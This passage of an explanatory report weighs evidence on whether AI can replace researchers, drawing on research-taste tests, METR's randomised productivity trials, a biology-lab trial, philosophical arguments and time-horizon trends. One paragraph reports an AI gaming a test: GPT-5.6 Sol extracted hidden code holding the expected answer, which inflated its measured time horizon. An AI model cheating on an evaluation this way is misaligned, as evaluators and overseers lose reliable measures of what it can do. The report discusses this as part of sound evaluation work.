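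Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Opus 4.6, then kept 92 pairs in which a researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

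The estimate for people depends on the method. Baig and colleagues got 77% by comparing scores that could come from different researchers for the two proposals. Where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. The best model was well below both figures.

Some of that gap may come from a misunderstanding of the task. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, and the instructions told raters not to dwell on how well it answered. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall 60% then implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is worse than guessing, so the model was probably applying a standard that the researchers did not share. When the testers hid the question, the models' agreement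 on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The 60% therefore partly reflects how well the model set aside the question, as well as the ability the test is named for.

The test also has a deeper problem with construct validity, because it measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. About 23% of their disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% from one of them misreading the proposal.

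### Why the results conflict

| Test | What people supplied | Who or what judged | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Problem and scoring rule | A program | AI |
| Weak-supervisor project | Problem, scoring rule and first methods | A program | AI |
| Shadow evaluations | Research question | Authors of the original papers | People |
| Next step after a person's mistake | Problem and work so far | Claude, with hindsight | AI |
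| Next step after a person's strong choice | Problem and work so far | Claude, with hindsight | People |
| TASTE | Two proposals to compare | AI safety researchers | People |

AI tends to beat human researchers when a program can compute the score. A model can then try something, check whether the score rose, and repeat this hundreds of times. For example, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks after spending up to 12 hours improving a working program.

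Opus 4.8 appears on both sides of the conflict, so differences between models cannot fully explain it. In TasteVal, it had a compute multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly as efficient as the best experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn let it write its own code as well, the multiplier was 0.80. But it also wrote the two papers that experts rejected in the shadow evaluations. The scaffolds and settings differed, but so did the work. The model could use the score to tell whether an idea was good in TasteVal, but had to decide that for itself in the shadow evaluations.

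Jaffe and Sherburn tested this difference more directly by hiding the scoring rule on four of their problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, and they would probably have done worse without the scoring rule too. So the experiment suggests that a clear score helps AI a great deal, but not that it helps AI more than it helps people.

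A clear score can also mislead testers when models get it without doing the work. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such tricks and found none in the final submissions of the newest models, which makes their result more trustworthy than an unchecked score.

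Experts can judge the parts of research that no program can score, but they disagree, work slowly and usually can't be prevented from guessing which paper is the AI's. That is why the shadow evaluations covered two papers, while a computer can score thousands of attempts. Testers prefer tasks that are easy to score, so published tests contain a larger share of work that suits AI than real research does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks with a clear score and 10% of tasks without one. If 90% of test tasks have a clear score but only half of real research tasks do, the AI will succeed at 73% of the test tasks and 45% of the real ones.

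### Whether engineering and good experiments make a researcher

Someone could combine the most favourable findings into an argument that AI can already replace researchers:

1. AI can do the engineering in a research project.
2. AI can design experiments and interpret their results as well as experts.
3. A researcher's work consists of engineering, designing experiments and interpreting the results.
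4. Therefore, AI can do a researcher's work.

The shadow evaluations support the first premise. TasteVal supports the second, at least for problems with a clear score and experiments that fit on one chip. The third premise is weaker, because researchers also choose the question and decide whether a result is good enough to publish, needs more work or should be abandoned. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems as part of research taste, but say they did not test it.

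Opus 4.8 is close to a counterexample. It did the engineering and designed experiments about as efficiently as the best experts, but it could not produce an acceptable paper. However, its multiplier is uncertain, and two papers are a small sample. Opus 5.5 is also about 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and nobody has published a shadow evaluation of it yet.

The missing abilities have been partly tested. The shadow evaluations tested whether agents know when a result is good enough, with mixed results. The AI reviewers correctly rejected draft after draft, but the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of finding a better approach. The tests of choosing a question are much weaker. TASTE tests comparing proposals rather than coming up with them, and only AI reviewers assessed the five papers on questions that agents chose.

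The outside test in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five unpublished insights does not fill this gap. The testers chose the problem because they already knew it held five insights worth finding. A researcher who picks a new question does not know whether there is anything to find. The test could also miss good judgement, because a useful sixth insight that the testers had not thought of would not have counted.

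Defenders of the argument can reply that choosing questions matters less than academics think. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with people making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while ideas that change the field come years apart. If so, a laboratory needs people only for a little direction, and AI could do nearly everything else. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing directions as people's only meaningful role in the weak-supervisor project.

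That understates what people did, because they also chose a problem that a program could score, built the datasets and removed shortcuts. Wen and colleagues think that designing such tests will become the main limit on this kind of research. But there is some evidence that directions from people are becoming less important. In the first project, agents did much better when people assigned them different directions, because without these they all converged on a few ideas. In the second, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents were choosing which method to try on a problem with a fixed score, so this result does not show that they can choose the problem.

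How much this matters depends on how much of AI research already consists of raising a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know, and no test described here measured it. If nearly all of it does, the rejected papers are weak evidence about how far AI could speed up a company's work. Even then, people would still be choosing which scores to raise, which AI has not been shown to do.

### Which claims the tests affect

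These tests refute the task claim. Opus 4.8 worked alone on the TasteVal problems, with a well-specified goal and up to 40 hours of computing time, and came close to the best human results. The weak-supervisor agents worked for days, and the agents in the shadow evaluations carried out long stretches of engineering without assistance. Doubts about the human baselines do not change this, because the claim is about whether AI can complete such tasks, not whether it does so better than people.

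The shadow evaluations are the most relevant evidence for the project claim because the agents had to plan the work and judge the results. They are moderate evidence that, in the summer of 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete a project to the standard of a leading conference. They are weaker evidence about the December models, which are considerably better at designing experiments. TasteVal and the weak-supervisor project show that AI has some of the abilities a project needs, but people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as success.

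The papers that passed review are evidence against the project claim, but whether they refute it depends on what counts as publishable and what counts as help. If a workshop paper is enough, AI Scientist-v2 may already have refuted the claim in 2025, provided that people did not choose its question or pick its best drafts. If the paper must be accepted at a leading conference, Zochi's comes closest to being a counterexample, but people helped prepare it for publication.

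## Randomised trials and why they are hard to run on AI

Most researchers who use AI work alongside it, so it also matters how much more they get done with it than without it. This difference, known as uplift, is hard for the researchers themselves to judge. A randomised trial measures it by randomly choosing which people or tasks get the AI.

### What chance does for a comparison

Suppose a company finds that developers who use AI finish more work than those who don't. The AI may have helped them, or the best developers may have been the first to try it. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, skill can't affect who gets it. Any difference between the groups then comes from the AI or from luck.

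People often take this to mean that the two groups are alike. They need not be, as Deaton and Cartwright explain in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). The difference between the groups' average results has two parts:

*observed difference* = *average effect of the treatment* + *difference in everything else that matters*

If experimenters could repeat the coin tosses many times for the same people, the last term would average out to zero. In a single trial it can be large, because one group may happen to get the best programmers. But randomisation lets statisticians calculate how large such chance differences are likely to be, and they use this to work out the trial's margin of error. The calculation assumes that people stay in the trial and follow their group's rules. If some secretly use the AI they were told to avoid, or quit because they dislike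 their group, the groups no longer differ only by chance.

Even a perfect trial gives an average for the people and tasks in it. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a guide for doctors, explains that random assignment is not random sampling. A drug trial can assign patients to treatment at random, but those patients are still the ones who came to the clinic and met the entry criteria. An AI trial likewise studies people who volunteered, using the models available at the time. Deaton and Cartwright therefore want a separate argument before anyone applies a result to other people. They support trials and object only to "magical thinking about them".

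### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known trial of AI and programming is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what randomisation can and can't do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks that they expected to take up to two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

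Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The coin tosses happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts. The raw difference in time was 34%, and it fell to 19% once Becker and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. They could make this adjustment only because the developers had written down their forecasts before the coin toss.

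Listing the tasks beforehand also let Becker and colleagues time work that the developers had already defined, rather than count output. Several earlier field trials counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into three.

They then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code very well, worked on large and complex projects, relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, and got unreliable output from the AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some of these conditions don't apply to someone starting a new project, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI would slow such a person down.

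A much larger trial suggests the warning was justified. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average productivity gain of 26%. Junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The two trials used different tools and measures, but their results could both be right, because METR recruited only the kind of developer who gained least in the larger trial.

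An average also hides differences between one person's tasks. One METR participant, who maintains software that imitates much of a web browser, did nine tasks with AI and ten without. With AI, a speed problem that the developer expected to solve in 30 minutes took more than four hours, as did a batch of tests expected to take one hour. When writing such tests, the AI sometimes produced three or four in a row that needed no changes before it went badly wrong. The developer's estimates were also off without AI. One bug fix took 6 minutes instead of the expected 20. A single task like these can't show whether AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it.

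### Felt and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (the correlation was about 0.6), so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general. Screen recordings suggest a possible reason. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster. The participant with the web browser project found that AI made repetitive tasks more engaging but didn't think it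 made them quicker.

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much value it adds. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how AI had changed the speed of their work and its value. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the gap may be because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, as with the 800 fixes at Anthropic.

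METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for a bias they knew about from the trial.

Even if people who report a threefold speed-up in 2026 are as wrong as the developers were in 2025, they are still faster with AI than without it. Adding the same 39 percentage points to their time leaves a speed-up of about 1.4 times, and multiplying their time by the same factor (119/80, or about 1.5) leaves one of about 2 times. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools. The trial is a good reason to distrust the size of the gains reported in company staff surveys, but it gives little support to the idea that there are none.

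### The trial that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Between them they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
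| Second trial, new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thought it likely that AI was now helping developers more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The problems were with who took part, what they worked on and how they recorded their time, not with the randomisation.

More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they chose. The people who expected most from AI were therefore missing from the trial. If they were right about how much it helped them, the trial underestimates the average gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more developers away.

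Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show a saving of 10%. That figure is correct for those six tasks, but randomising them can't show how much time AI would save on the other four.

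Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Because this happened after the toss, it undermines the comparison between tasks done with and without AI. If people gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the average time without AI was too short, which again makes AI look less useful than it was.

The way developers record their time could bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose an agent works on a task for an hour, while the developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it and the other fifty on something else. If the developer records the full hour, nearly all of the saving is hidden. If they record ten minutes, the saving in labour is captured, but the time lost switching between tasks may be left out. The time saved also understates the benefit if people write more tests and documentation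 when AI is available, and overstates it if they accept worse code.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This seems right, since the clearest biases all make AI look less useful. But the conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial showed they can badly misjudge AI's effect on their time. If the tasks they held back were no better suited to AI than the rest, leaving them out would have biased the estimates little.

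The results are better evidence that something changed than of how much it changed. If AI's effect had stayed the same, a shift from 19% more time to 18% less would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. This is a rough calculation that treats the first trial and the returning developers' results as independent, and ignores the fact that only ten of the original 16 developers came back.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

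AI is at its best in work done on a screen, such as programming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles, with no teaching beyond safety training and an introduction to AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

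Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, which means chance could easily produce a gap this size if AI had no effect.

The non-significant result doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. A non-significant result has a probability of about 95% if AI makes no difference and 64% if it doubles the odds, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should now give "no difference" a 60% chance. The confidence interval also includes large effects in both directions, from AI cutting the success rate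 by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the work. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. AI probably helped a little, but the trial was too small to show whether it helped people finish.

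Results on computer-based tasks look very different. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices answered biology questions on a screen and were about four times as accurate with AI. Some of the same models were used in the laboratory trial. The two studies measured different things, so their figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

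Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experience with AI in the laboratory seems to have lowered people's opinion of it, whereas METR's developers had overrated a tool they were using.

### Trials take longer than models last

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the last weeks of the trial, and the AI group could use them, so the result doesn't reflect a single set of models. METR's second trial also took six months from start to report. At the recent pace that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, the best models would become four times as efficient at designing experiments in that time.

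Tests without human participants have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

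If AI helped a group of people in 2025, better models would probably help similar people at least as much, but a finding that AI did not help them can become outdated with the next release. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down by 19% is therefore a poor guide to December 2026, although people still cite it. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed should hold for longer because it is about people, but developers have also had more practice with AI since then.

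The comparison group also changes as people get used to working with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites interviews with 16 people who had run such trials, and shifting user baselines were among the difficulties they reported. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who is out of practice will be slower without AI than they were in 2023. That slowdown would increase the uplift a trial attributes to AI.

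### Designs that might work better

A company could run a trial without asking anyone to give up AI by staggering access to each new model. It would randomly choose which teams get the model first, and the others would keep the old one for a month. Anthropic could have done this when it opened Mythos Preview to its staff in February 2026. Few people would refuse to take part, and the company would lose little. But the trial would measure the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over having no AI. To estimate the total gain, the company would have to multiply the gains from many releases, which would compound their errors. Teams that share code would also share some of the benefit, which would make the new model look less useful.

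In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, accidentally creating something similar to a randomised trial. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who had never used it. Most of the 297 switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Developers were not randomly assigned to use Fable 5, but the directive cut off all who did, regardless of what they were working on.

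The share of changes accepted was a weak measure because projects had already accepted about 93% of these developers' changes before Fable 5 came out, which left a better model little room to raise it. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the changes had been accepted by the same people who wrote them. The number of accepted changes has no such ceiling. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched got 2.4% more changes accepted per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. This is better evidence against a large immediate gain, although developers chose when to switch, and one week is a short time to learn what a new model can do.

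Random encouragement is another way to avoid a ban. Everyone may use AI, but a randomly chosen half get training, reminders or free credits. If the encouragement affects the work only by increasing the use of AI, then:

*effect of using AI* = *difference in results* / *difference in use*

Suppose that encouraged developers use AI on 80% of their tasks and the others on 60%, and that the encouraged group takes 4% less time overall. Using AI then saves 4/0.2, or 20%, of the time on the tasks where developers used it because of the encouragement. This estimate does not measure the effect on people who would use AI anyway, who may gain the most. Because the encouragement dilutes the effect to a fifth of its size, the trial also needs about 25 times as many tasks to be as precise as one that assigns AI use directly. The design is hard to use in a laboratory where everyone already uses AI all day,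 because encouragement would barely change how much they use it.

Fixed tasks prevent participants from withholding tasks they would hate to do without AI. METR lists this among its options, along with shorter and better-paid trials. But a task that suits everyone can't depend on years of experience with one project, and that experience was among the likely reasons for the slowdown in 2025. A short task can also miss problems that appear later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gave 59 computer science students a programming task and then asked them to extend the result. Coding agents made the students more productive at first but left them with a weaker understanding of the code, which made it harder to extend.

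METR also considered randomly assigning developers, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind. But it would drive away even more of the developers who refuse to give up AI, and it would make the estimate less precise.

Frequent small trials would keep up with new models but give less precise results. The confidence interval for METR's new developers was 24 percentage points wide. With a quarter as many tasks, it would be about twice as wide, too wide to detect a 10% time saving. But people now claim much larger gains. Working four times as fast would cut the time by 75%, and even a small trial could distinguish that from no gain. Larger claims therefore weaken the case for waiting until a large trial is possible.

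Researchers disagree about how much precision to demand. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, not test whether uplift occurred. A small trial could do some of each by recording how people work as well as how long they take. The recordings can't make an estimate more precise, but they help researchers judge whether a result will carry over to the next model. For example, if developers lost time correcting unreliable code, a more reliable model should remove that loss.

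Whatever the design, trials should report their results by model version. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version for the whole trial, which makes the result clear, but it may be out of date by publication. Letting people upgrade keeps the trial realistic but mixes several models in one average. Recording the version used for each task is a reasonable compromise, although the comparison between versions isn't randomised if people chose which one to use. If that comparison matters, the trial should also assign versions at random.

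METR has also estimated AI's time savings without running a trial. It had an AI estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 records of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, depending on the person, and METR (2026) treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The records are easy to collect and up to date, but they include work that nobody would have done by hand. Combined with a trial that leaves out the tasks where AI helps most, they could at least give a rough range for the gain.

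Staggered access looks like the most practical of these designs for AI companies, because it needs no ban and they already release new models every few months. Such a trial would be most useful if they committed to a measure of success beforehand and published the result even if the new model made no difference.

### Why uplift says little about replacement

All these trials measure what people do with AI, so they can show whether it speeds people up but not whether it can replace them. Even if an AI could do the whole task alone, a trial could find that it slows experts down because they insist on checking every line.

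Something like this may have happened in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no human help, could often get the main part of a task right on several of the same projects. The agents usually didn't finish the job, because they left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. But the AI that was slowing experts down could already do a good part of their work alone. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence even for the task claim in 2025, and no evidence for the permanent claim.

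A trial of whether AI can replace researchers would need a group of tasks that AI does alone. A laboratory could randomly assign some tasks to researchers with AI and others to AI by itself, and have reviewers judge the results blind. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the refusals to do so that spoiled METR's second trial should not arise. The laboratory would have to accept that some of the AI's work would fail, and keep its researchers from fixing that work before the reviewers saw it.

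## What could support a claim that AI will never replace researchers

The claim that AI will never replace researchers covers every AI system that anyone will ever build, so tests of current systems can't confirm it. If a laboratory compared AI alone with its researchers and the AI did badly, that would be evidence about that AI and perhaps similar systems. People who say "never", and people who say "soon", therefore have to rely on arguments from principle, the record of past predictions, and trends.

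### Arguments from principle

Brains are physical objects that do research, so anyone who argues that machines can never do research has to name something that brains have and engineers could never produce.

The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it is the ability to see that certain mathematical statements are true. His argument, which he developed most fully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that it can't prove. In outline, Penrose argues:

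1. If a computer could do everything that mathematicians do, some formal system would contain every mathematical truth that they can establish.
2. If that system proves only truths, Gödel's theorem supplies a true statement that it can't prove.
3. Mathematicians can see that the system proves only truths, so they can see that this statement is true.
4. Therefore, mathematicians can establish a truth that the system can't prove, and no computer can do everything they do.

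The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Penrose's argument that a program matching human mathematicians could be far too long for anyone to understand, in which case nobody would know whether everything it proves is true. Penrose replied that people would not have to understand the finished program. If it had learned its mathematics, its builders would know the learning procedure and could reason from that. This reply looks weaker now than it did in 1994, because developers know how they train their models but can't tell from this whether all of a model's conclusions are true.

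Even if Penrose is right, research may not require the ability he describes. Mathematicians can, in principle, write nearly all the proofs they publish in a formal system such as Lean. A machine that could prove everything except some exotic statement about its own rules would still be a very good mathematician. Penrose's conclusion also applies only to computers. He thinks brains exploit physics that computers don't, and someone might one day build a device that exploits it too.

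The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Experts rely on know-how that they acquire through practice, with a body, in the world.
2. Nobody can write down all of this know-how as facts and rules.
3. A computer can only apply facts and rules that someone has written down.
4. Therefore, a computer can't have an expert's skill.

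The first two premises fit research well. Good experimenters often sense that a result is suspicious before they can say why. But the third premise is false of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, because they learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Dreyfus accepted in the 1992 edition that his original argument does not apply to them. He replied that a network must also generalise from its examples the way people do, and that this would require human needs and a human-like body.

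One argument is that AI can't replace researchers without a body. Language models have done much better without bodies than this argument would lead anyone to expect, though it may hold up better for skills such as handling cells. Either way, it doesn't show that AI will never replace researchers, because engineers can build robots.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they argue that nobody could find the right program in a reasonable time:

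1. To make a human-like AI from data, engineers must use samples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves as people do more often than chance would.
2. No efficient method can do this for every possible pattern of behaviour.
3. Human behaviour is not a special case that is easier to learn.
4. Therefore, engineers can't make a human-like AI from data in practice.

The second premise is a theorem, given a standard assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that the learning problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that almost all computer scientists believe have no efficient general solution. The third premise is the doubtful one, and the paper leaves it mostly implicit. Michael Guerzhoy objected in 2024 that the proof allows arbitrary patterns of behaviour, while human behaviour has a structure that a learning method might exploit. Finding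 the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians solved one case with 85,900 points.

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate such doubts and point out that their assumptions are generous. Their imaginary engineer has perfect data and can use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and the program only has to do slightly better than chance. Real engineers face harder conditions. But even if no method works on every pattern, one may still work on the pattern that people actually produce. The theorem is also about imitating people, and a system could do research in a way that no person would.

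### The record of past predictions

Believers in AI have often been wrong about how soon it would match people. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted with Allen Newell that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis, which is one of a radiologist's tasks.

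Doubters have made equally bad predictions. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it, but Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen.

Forecasts have continued to err in both directions. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below what METR then found at Anthropic. *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario from 2025, had AI completing software tasks that take people months by now, and people disagree about which way it was wrong. Naam calculates that it overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than a hundred. Mowshowitz compares the pace of AI research instead,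 and thinks METR's finding puts AI several months ahead of the scenario.

Collections of failed predictions are a biased sample, because people retell the spectacular failures and forget the dull predictions that came true. Time can also refute a claim that AI will never do something, but can't confirm it. Suppose that in 1970 people named 100 things AI would never do, and were right about 60 of them. If AI has since done 25 of the other 40, the record contains 25 refuted claims and no confirmed ones, although most of the claims are true. The refutations show that confident sceptics are sometimes wrong, but not how often.

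Critics also restate predictions afterwards as stronger claims. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that chess programs played badly, and in 1967 he lost to one. People have teased him ever since for saying that computers could not play chess, but he insisted that he had only described the programs of the time.

A fair count of predictions would start from a body of writing chosen in advance, such as every paper at certain conferences. Someone who did not know the outcomes would record each prediction's exact wording, date and degree of confidence. The count would include predictions that came true and those that are still open, and it would apply the same rules to predictions from both camps. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made a start in 2012 with 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of these put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which suggests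 that many forecasters were choosing dates that felt comfortably far away. Even a perfect count would show only how far to trust people who make predictions, not whether a particular ability is out of reach for AI.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI usually finishes them much faster than a human would.

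METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs each model six times on each task. It then fits a curve, which can be written as:

*chance of success* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half on average, but it varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

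From 2019 to early 2025, AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, doubled about every seven months. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. These figures have become very rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

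Mythos Preview reached METR's 16-hour limit in May 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, depended on how METR treated runs with cheating, and excluding those runs gave a third estimate of about 71 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

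### From longer tasks to replacement

The inference that people draw from this trend has three premises:

1. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months.
2. It will go on doubling at about that pace.
3. A research project is a long task of the kind that METR measures.
4. Therefore, AI will be able to complete whole research projects within a few years.

Suppose a project takes one person a year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings. Counting from April 2026, AI's time horizon would reach 2,000 hours in August 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in May 2030 if it doubles every seven.

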